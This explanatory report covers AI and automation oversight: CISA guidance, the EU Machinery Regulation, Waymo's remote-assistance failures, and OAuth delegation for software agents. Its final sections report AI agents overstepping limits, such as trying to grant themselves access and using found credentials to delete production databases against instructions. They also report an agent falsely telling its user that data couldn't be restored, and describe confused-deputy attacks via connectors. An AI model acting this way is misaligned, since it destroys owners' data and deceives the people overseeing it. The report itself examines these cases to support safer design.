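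False alarms can undermine these measures, because operators who have dealt with many of them may be slow to respond to the next alarm. CISA tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. For example, if one in every 1,000 checks involves a real fault, an AI monitor that catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy checks will raise about ten false alarms for every true one.

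CISA recommends testing an AI system on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. It also wants suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products and let operators switch those features off. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, which will help investigators.

These recommendations are voluntary, and CISA wrote them for critical infrastructure such as power stations and waterworks. They set no maximum error rate for AI, and CISA presents no trials of them. A bracket supplier can still use most of them because its machinery is similar and fails in similar ways.

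### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU law on machine safety will change on 20 January 2027, when the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive. Some texts still give the date as 14 January, but the EU corrected it within days of publishing the regulation, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains.

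The regulation treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component if a company sells it separately. Stricter rules apply to components with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that machine learning can change how they behave. An independent body must assess such a component if it performs a safety function, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. This requirement would apply to a scanner that kept learning to recognise people while in use. It is less clear whether it applies to a scanner whose model is fixed after training, because that scanner's behaviour no longer evolves.

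The palletising agent performs no safety function, so it would probably not need this independent assessment however much it learned. But the manufacturer's own risk assessment must cover planned software updates and any intended change in the machine's behaviour over its lifetime. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, says this applies particularly to the space a machine moves in and the tasks it performs. Software with a safety function must also store data each time it makes a decision.

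The EU amended these rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The official reason, quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, is to simplify the rules and take account of the specific nature of the sector.

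Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that moving machinery out of the AI Act leaves workers without equivalent protection for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a person, with no record that would let the driver find out why. The concern about missing records is reasonable, but the move doesn't by itself create the gap. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so workers lose a year either way, and the Act wouldn't have protected the forklift driver any sooner. The move does add the risk that the Commission finishes the new machinery requirements late or makes them weaker than the AI Act's, although the amendment obliges it to reflect those.

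The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. A system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software intended solely for automation or better performance doesn't qualify. The palletising agent would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though its choice of speed affects how much time a worker has to get out of the way. This exclusion is acceptable only if a separate safety function actually caps the speed.

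A company that uses a machine can take on the manufacturer's duties by changing it. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a modification is "substantial" if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs significant new protective measures.

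Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure manufacturers use to show that a machine meets the legal requirements. They don't have to repeat tests on parts of the production line that the change doesn't affect. Ordinary repairs and maintenance don't count as such a change as long as the machine still meets the requirements. Who compensates an injured worker is a separate legal matter.

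An agent that sets the palletising arm to 0.8 m/s, within the tested range, changes nothing legally. If the agent writes new code that runs the arm at 2 m/s, and the supplier has to extend the stopping zone to 2.64 m, the modification is probably substantial. The supplier would have to do the assessment, since an agent can't take on legal duties. If the safety function still caps the arm at 1 m/s, the new code hasn't increased the risk from speed, though it might create another hazard by swinging the load over a walkway.

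If an agent rewrote the code every night, the supplier would have to consider this question each time, which is a strong practical reason to let the agent change settings instead. Before buying the arm, the supplier can also ask the manufacturer and the integrator to include the agent's full range of settings in the original risk assessment, so that the manufacturer will have planned for any change within that range.

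## Supervising driverless vehicles from a distance

Stopping usually makes a robot arm safe, but a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance, and nobody is on board to move it. Companies therefore rely on remote assistance staff, who may work in another country and who advise the vehicle but don't drive it. This arrangement fails if the vehicle doesn't send a request for help, if nobody answers in time or if the answer is wrong. All three failures happened with Waymo's cars in 2025 and 2026.

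### How a vehicle asks for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. For Aurora, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the staff to dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Most of the other companies described a similar procedure:

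1. The vehicle meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. A Motional car typically stops or slows to a crawl before it asks. A Waymo car may ask even when it could confidently carry on.
2. Software assigns the request to a free member of staff. At Waymo, this person must be certified for that type of request.
3. The staff member looks at the scene through the vehicle's cameras and other sensors. At Motional and Zoox they also see what the vehicle intends to do.
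4. They answer a question, approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.
5. The vehicle compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The staff member becomes available for the next request.

In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that answering a car's question takes seconds on average, and that its cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies. As an example of the fifth step, it described a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route, then went ahead once the road was clear.

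Waymo's staff don't watch the cars between requests. This avoids the problem in the Tempe crash, where a safety driver had to keep watching a car that nearly always drove well.

Staff can also help after a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. No remote agent could have prevented the collision, because Waymo's requests for remote help aren't designed for emergencies that develop within a second or two.

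### What happens if the link fails

If a vehicle loses its connection or gets no answer, it should reach a minimal risk condition by itself. An Aurora lorry would pull off the freeway, and a Waymo car would keep driving until it found a suitable place to pull over. A Motional car might stay where it had stopped until field staff arrived.

The term "minimal risk condition" doesn't specify how good the stopping place has to be. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard in SAE J3016, the document that defines levels of driving automation. A level 4 vehicle must handle its own failures within the conditions it is designed for, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that if a car pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver wouldn't, level 3 is arguably the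 better description.

When there aren't enough remote staff, cars that wait at the roadside mostly inconvenience their passengers, but cars that wait in traffic lanes can block a street.

### Advice and remote driving

Tesla differs most from the others because its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, such as to move it out of a dangerous position. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

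The delays below come from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office analyzed their answers. These delays are for one-way transmission and exclude the time a person takes to think and reply.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Where staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
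| May Mobility | No | Michigan | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median of 150 ms in the US and 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

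Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver would see a pedestrian four metres late, and the command to brake would add further delay. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car would travel 1.3 metres. A remote adviser takes seconds to read the scene, so the extra tenth of a second when advising from the Philippines makes little difference. Markey's office treats the extra delay as a serious risk, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

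Its concern about licences is harder to dismiss. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold a Philippine driving licence, although Waymo trains them on local US road rules. The other companies require a US licence, though Motional exempts a few people who can't get one because of a disability. Someone who learned to drive elsewhere may be slower to recognise an unfamiliar American sign or signal. Waymo reserves complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for its US staff. A comparison of error rates between sites would show whether that is enough, but none of the letters includes one.

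Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help the vehicles. Waymo and May Mobility called this confidential business information. Motional did reveal that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and, more recently, about 6%. That suggests its software has improved at getting around obstacles, but the total number of requests may not have fallen.

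Many requests for remote help wouldn't by themselves mean that a car drives badly, since a car programmed to be cautious may request confirmation it doesn't strictly need. But without knowing the number of requests, an outsider can't judge whether a company has enough staff for days when unusually many cars need help.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions.

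Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo eventually suspended its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

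Waymo's account didn't give the number of stalled cars or mention any delayed emergency vehicle. Those details came from a hearing that a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis (driverless taxis) had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the car by hand, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two of them.

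At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Other reports give nearly 1,600 stops rather than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Both figures probably count stops, because one car can stall at several junctions in an evening. Two months later, Waymo's whole fleet was about 3,000 cars in six cities, so 1,500 different cars would have been about half of it. The number of separate cars that stalled was therefore probably well below 1,500.

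Waymo apologised at the hearing. It said the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline for emergency workers, and city officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour. Waymo and the city agreed that emergency workers had been moving too many disabled cars. The company said it had adjusted its driving software, given hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency.

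Waymo would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would be able to respond faster. It also withheld the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although its paper *Advice, not control* (2026), published two weeks earlier, gives roughly 70 staff on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 vehicles per person. Those totals don't show the ratio for a single city on a bad evening, which would have been more useful to the supervisors.

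### How the queue builds up

A simple calculation with Waymo's February figures shows how a fleet with enough staff on most days can still clog a city. Everything except the 70 staff and 3,000 vehicles is an assumption:

- Each request takes a member of staff 30 seconds, and any of them can handle any request.
- A vehicle normally makes one request an hour.
- In a blackout, 800 vehicles each ask again three minutes after every answer, and stand still until they get the next one.
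- The other 2,200 vehicles carry on as usual.

If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. On a normal day, 3,000 vehicles send 50 requests a minute, which would keep only 25 people busy.

In the blackout, the 2,200 unaffected cars still make about 37 requests a minute, so staff can give the 800 affected cars about 103 answers a minute. If each affected car drives for 3 minutes and then waits for *W* minutes, the 800 cars make 800/(3 + *W*) requests a minute. The queue stops growing when this rate equals 103, at which point each wait lasts about 4.7 minutes and about 490 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

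The table compares ways to shorten the queue. The waits include the 30 seconds it takes to deal with the request. The figures leave out random bunching, which would make them somewhat worse.

| Change | Affected cars standing still | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 4.7 minutes |
| 30 more staff | 310 | 1.9 minutes |
| 63 more staff | 114 | 0.5 minutes |
| Cars ask after 6 minutes of driving instead of 3 | 180 | 1.7 minutes |
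| Cars ask after 10 minutes of driving | 38 | 0.5 minutes |
| The company takes 400 of the 800 cars off the road | 90 | 0.9 minutes |

Each extra staff member shortens the queue only a little. One more person can give two more answers a minute, and each answer keeps a car moving for three minutes, so that person keeps six more cars moving. The company would need almost twice its normal staff to remove the queue, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

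Reducing the number of requests is more effective. Waymo did this after the blackout by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, but this means nobody confirms those decisions. That matters little if staff had rarely corrected the cars at dark signals, but Waymo hasn't published how often they did.

Suspending the service early also works well, provided the company acts while the cars can still reach a parking place. Suspension strands passengers, so managers will be tempted to delay it. A rule set in advance would help, such as accepting no new rides in a city once the average wait exceeds one minute. The best plan probably combines such a rule with fewer requests and some trained staff on call.

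The example probably overstates the problem on normal days, since Waymo's cars resolve most questions without an answer. It also overstates capacity, because not everyone on duty is certified for every request, and it assumes an orderly queue. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so the order of answers mattered. Freeing the car at the front might release five behind it, which could not move even if their own requests were answered first.

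Waymo's planned growth will make surges in help requests larger. The company says its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves, so a fleet five times the size may not need five times the staff on a normal day. But a blackout affects every car in the area at once, and averages over normal days don't show how many requests those cars would send.

Robotaxis have stopped in large numbers in both San Francisco and Wuhan, China. Remote staff can help in such cases only if the cars can still receive their answers and act on them. Otherwise people have to go out and move each car, and a company needs a separate plan for that.

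### When the remote answer is wrong

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus loading pupils. According to the NTSB, the car sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

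All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more believable when the car can detect the mistake itself. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, for example, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the car had requested help because it could not confidently identify what its sensors had detected, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

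Markey's office also asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had given them an outdated picture. Since the agent was in Michigan, Waymo's use of overseas staff can't explain the error. A better safeguard would focus on preventing a wrong "no", which could have killed a child, since a wrong "yes" would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute. For questions like this one, Waymo could require two people to agree before the car moves, or keep the car stopped until its cameras show that the bus has folded in its stop arms.

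The wrong answer was part of a larger problem with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says the cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off before the bus had finished its stop.

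Waymo said it had installed the fix on all affected vehicles by November 2025. On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the date Waymo gave. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* includes the company's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but doesn't prove that there were no violations, since a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

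### When the car doesn't ask

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

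Waymo stopped freeway driving in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning them to freeways on 25 June. Part of the remedy was to make more remote assistance available once a car had entered a construction zone. This could help the car leave the zone, but workers are already in danger once it has entered.

The problem recurred in the autumn. Three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department announced the ban six days later.

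CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* explains that the ban lasts until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other US markets, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports, but continued to serve ordinary streets. The ban was still in force in late November.

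On 20 November Waymo announced further recalls. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-news site AutoSpies, reports that the filings covered 4,488 vehicles and that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. For now, the company's remedy is to keep them off freeways.

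The other recall followed a crash on 8 May. A police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished the recall's software update in early November.

Waymo also recalled its cars in May because of how they responded to flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it couldn't cross.

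Hiring more remote staff would have done little to prevent these incidents, because the cars carried on when they should have stopped. Waymo can give its cars better information beforehand, such as the list of planned closures it provided after the first incidents in Phoenix. People at the scene also need a way to reach the fleet. Under California law, emergency officials can set a geofence, a virtual boundary that driverless cars have to stay outside. At the March hearing, San Francisco's officials insisted that Waymo comply with these geofences. A geofence works even if the car can't interpret the scene, but somebody has to set it first, and an officer who suddenly has to hold back traffic may not have time.

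### What crash rates measure

Waymo's crash record looks much better than this list of incidents suggests. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also found, from federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the fleet grew. For example, a fleet that drives four times as far while its crash rate drops by a quarter would have three times as many crashes.

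The rate is the better measure of whether a Waymo car is safer per mile than a human driver, and it favours Waymo by a wide margin. But the 90% figure is Waymo's own and depends on how the company estimated the human rate. It is also weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers only in November 2025 and most of the 127 million miles must come from slower streets.

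Evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or 1.2 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, human driving would have led to only one or two deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

The crash rate also reflects the whole operation, including remote assistance and the company's decisions to suspend service in floods or stay off freeways, so it doesn't show how safely the cars would drive without these measures. If Waymo cut its remote staff or returned to freeways too early, its record so far would be a poor predictor of later crashes.

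Crash rates would leave out most of the incidents in San Francisco, Austin and Burlingame, because nothing collided. Yet a patient who waits 40 minutes longer for an ambulance may suffer serious harm without a crash. Incident counts do include such failures, but they don't show how often the failures happen per mile or how often human drivers do the same. In Austin, for example, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

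A regulator would need different figures to judge supervision, such as how long requests go unanswered on the worst days and how many minutes stopped cars block a lane per million miles driven. Companies could report both without revealing how their software works. The city's supervisors asked Waymo how long its cars had blocked the streets on 20 December, and the company declined to say.

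## Giving software agents an identity and limited permissions

What an agent can do in business software depends mostly on the accounts it can use. If the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent logs in with the senior buyer's password, the order system can't distinguish its orders from hers. The agent can also do everything she can, including work unrelated to brackets. The manufacturer can avoid both problems by giving the agent its own identity (a name no other program uses and a credential that proves it) and only the permissions its work requires.

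People let agents log in as them because it's a quick way to get started. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this common and warns that it undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action. If an order for 1,000 brackets went out by mistake, the log would look the same whether the buyer or her agent had placed it, so she could blame the agent for her own error.

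### Four ways to log in

A service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, at least keeps the agent out of the buyer's account. But if several programs share it, nobody can tell from the log which one acted or on whose behalf.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes developers testing an agent that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request. If an agent used a shared administrator account, such an attempt could succeed, and the log would contain only a valid grant by an administrator.

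| The agent uses | Whom the order system's log names | What the agent can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's login | The buyer | Everything she can | Nobody can separate her actions from the agent's |
| A shared service account | The account | Whatever any program on the account needs | The log doesn't show which program acted, or for whom |
| Its own identity | The agent | What its job requires | The log may not show who asked |
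| Delegated authority | The buyer and the agent | Only what both may do | Every system has to check and record both names |

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins and says an agent's identity should depend on whom it works for. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it should act under its own identity. An agent that changes servers at an engineer's request should carry both the engineer's identity and its own.

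Thakker's rule is sensible but awkward to apply to the bracket order. The purchasing agent tops up stock without anyone asking, so there is no requester to name. The manufacturer could put the head of purchasing's name on every order, but the log would then list her as the requester of orders she had never heard of. It's more accurate to log the agent alone and keep a separate record of who owns it.

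### One order, step by step

Suppose the senior buyer asks the purchasing agent for 100 brackets, and that agent passes the job to a second agent that places orders. The most established way to name everyone involved is part of OAuth, a family of standards that let a program use a service on someone's behalf without knowing their password. The program presents a token, a piece of data, usually signed, that sets out what its holder may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020; RFC 8693) defines how a program trades one token for another.

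The standard allows both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only the buyer, so the agent again looks exactly like her. With delegation, which the example below uses, the token also names the agent.

1. The buyer signs in. The manufacturer's authorization server, the program that issues its tokens, gives her a token that names her as the subject. An optional field called `may_act` names the purchasing agent as a program that may act for her.
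2. The purchasing agent sends the server two tokens. The buyer's is the subject token, which identifies the person it acts for. The agent's own is the actor token, which identifies who will act. The agent also specifies where it wants to use the new token and for what.
3. The server checks both tokens against the manufacturer's rules and issues a new one. The buyer is still the subject, and the purchasing agent is now the actor.
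4. The purchasing agent passes the job and the new token to the ordering agent.
5. The ordering agent trades that token, along with its own actor token, for a third one that works only at the order system.
6. The order system checks that the third token is genuine, current, meant for it and sufficient for the order. It then accepts the order.

A simplified version of the third token looks like this:

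```json
{
  "iss": "manufacturer-authorization-server",
  "sub": "senior-buyer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "order-system",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": "09:01"
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, `sub` the subject and `aud` the system that should accept the token. The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. A third agent would push both down one level. The `scope` field lists the permissions, and `exp` gives the expiry time, which a real token records in seconds since 1970.

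A token's permissions and lifetime should shrink each time it is passed on, because each additional holder is another chance for someone to steal or misuse it.

| Token | Current actor | Where it works | Permissions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Authorization server | Read stock, change stock, create and cancel orders | 60 minutes |
| Second | Purchasing agent | Ordering agent | Create and cancel orders | 10 minutes |
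| Third | Ordering agent | Order system | Create orders | 1 minute |

The standard suggests limits like these but doesn't require them. In its examples, one token lasts a minute and others last an hour. A token with two permissions at three services grants both permissions at all three, so broad requests also grant more than they appear to.

Even the third token would allow an order for 10,000 brackets, since its scope doesn't limit the quantity. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer part of OAuth, can describe a single action in detail, such as one order for 100 brackets. The order system still needs its own limit in case the agent requests too much.

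### What the list of earlier agents is worth

When the order system decides whether to accept the order, it may consider the token's main fields and the current actor, but not the earlier actors, which Jones calls "informational only". The system therefore can't reject the order on the grounds that the purchasing agent appears in the nested field, even if the manufacturer has forbidden that agent to order anything.

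This rule keeps the decision simple, but the authorization server must then enforce limits on earlier agents when it issues each token. Otherwise the purchasing agent could get around a ban on ordering by passing the job to an agent that is allowed to order. The server should refuse any exchange that would add a permission the incoming token lacks.

The list is also weaker evidence than it looks. The server may sign the token as a whole, but the standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. It also doesn't require the server to check that the subject token and the actor token come from the same job. An attacker who controls an agent could therefore combine tokens from different jobs, and the resulting list might show a handover that never happened. An investigator should compare the list with each agent's own records before relying on it.

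### Taking permissions back

Revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens that agents obtained by exchanging it. The standard treats an exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Companies can build such a link themselves.

Suppose the manufacturer suspends the buyer's account just after the purchasing agent receives its ten-minute token. If the authorization server doesn't check her account again, the ordering agent can keep exchanging that token for one-minute tokens until it expires, and the last of these will work for another minute, so orders could continue for 11 minutes. If the server checks her account at every exchange, orders can continue for only one minute. If every token lasted an hour and the server never rechecked her account, they could continue for two hours.

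Short lifetimes also have drawbacks. An agent on a long job has to keep renewing its tokens, and if the authorization server goes down, every agent soon stops. To handle renewal, some developers give the agent a refresh token, which it can trade for new access tokens. Thakker warns that this amounts to giving the agent a long-lived secret. Many services also still accept API keys, fixed strings that work for anyone who has them and may never expire.

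At a NIST workshop in May 2026, more than 400 participants discussed how to contain an agent that an attacker has taken over. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop report says that isolating one computer may not be enough, because the agent can still reach other services, and that revoking credentials needs more attention. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, similarly argues that official incident guidance neglects identities and tokens. He is a security executive, so he may have a commercial interest in the subject, but the bracket example supports his point, because the manufacturer can't stop the orders quickly unless it knows which tokens are still valid.

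### Confused deputies

The programmer Norm Hardy described the confused-deputy problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, it overwrote the bills. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it never checked whose permission it was using.

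The purchasing agent has the same weakness. A clerk at the supplier can't change the manufacturer's stock records directly, but the agent changes them because of what the clerk typed into the portal. Naming the people involved doesn't prevent this. The agent makes the change with its own valid token, which doesn't show that the clerk's text prompted it.

Connectors make such problems common. According to IMDA, the Model Context Protocol is a standard way for agents to communicate with tools, and Agent2Agent is a standard way for them to communicate with each other. *MCP Security Best Practices* describes connectors as intermediaries between the agent, its model and other services, and notes that people often install them from strangers. A connector often uses its own credential to access a service for many agents, so the service cannot tell which agent is using it.

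The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol lists the confused deputy as its first attack. In one version, a buyer has already allowed a connector to use her account at a supplier's portal, and the portal has stored her consent. An attacker registers his own program with the connector and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the portal recognises the connector, skips the consent screen and issues a code, which the connector passes to the attacker's program. To prevent this, the connector has to get her consent separately for each program that uses it.

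Agent2Agent creates a similar risk. An agent can prove which company it belongs to and still request something that the person it acts for isn't allowed to do. If the receiving agent uses its own broader permissions to fulfil the request, it becomes the confused deputy.

Some companies keep credentials away from agents by using a proxy, a program that adds the credential to each outgoing request. This makes credentials harder to steal, but Thakker notes that a proxy that adds them to any request it receives is itself a confused deputy. The proxy should check which agent sent each request and forward requests only to approved destinations.

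### What is adopted and what is still a draft

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the main US government project on agent identity. The project began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) set out ten principles based partly on those responses. Under these principles, each agent should have an identity that people can trace to whoever launched it, its access should be minimal and temporary, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

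The principles aren't binding, and NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them. It plans to end the project with a practice guide that includes worked examples. In mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use instead of "AI".) In September, NIST (2026) published the final version of a related document on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

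The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. The paper describes existing tools for today's agents and treats delegated authority and access control for highly autonomous agents as open problems (South et al., 2025). In a March 2026 response to NIST, the foundation emphasized that people expect identity systems to make detailed decisions about what agents may do, but companies are still at an early stage of installing systems that can (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

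The technical standards are at very different stages:

- **Adopted:** the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, approved token exchange in 2020. It approved Rich Authorization Requests in 2023, along with a method of tying a token to its rightful holder so that a stolen copy doesn't work.
- **Industry guidance:** Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. Companies can follow it, but it isn't an internet standard.
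- **Individual drafts:** Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose ways to preserve and check the list of earlier agents. Their June draft expires on 17 December 2026. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe agents across companies. The first version carried an expiry date of 1 November.

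Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, so neither proposal has official standing. The manufacturer can use token exchange inside its own business today. Passing a verifiable list of agents to the supplier is harder because no standard yet defines a format, so the two companies would have to agree on one.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database after Jason Lemkin, the founder using it, had told it not to change anything. Better identification would have changed little, since everyone knew which agent had done it. The agent still had permission to write to the live data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which limits agents' permissions. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later did.

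An agent can get around its limits by using credentials it finds. According to Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, this happened in April 2026, when a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with a credential in a test environment. The agent searched for another and found a token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent used it to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

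A separate identity with narrow permissions wouldn't have been enough here, because the agent used a different credential. NIST's August post warns that people often leave keys in configuration files, and that agents may find them while looking for another route to their goal. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the loss. So would a token tied to the computer it was issued for, provided the agent was running on a different computer.

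### The Amazon outage

The Kiro outage, in which Amazon's coding agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline, led to a public dispute about the cause. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

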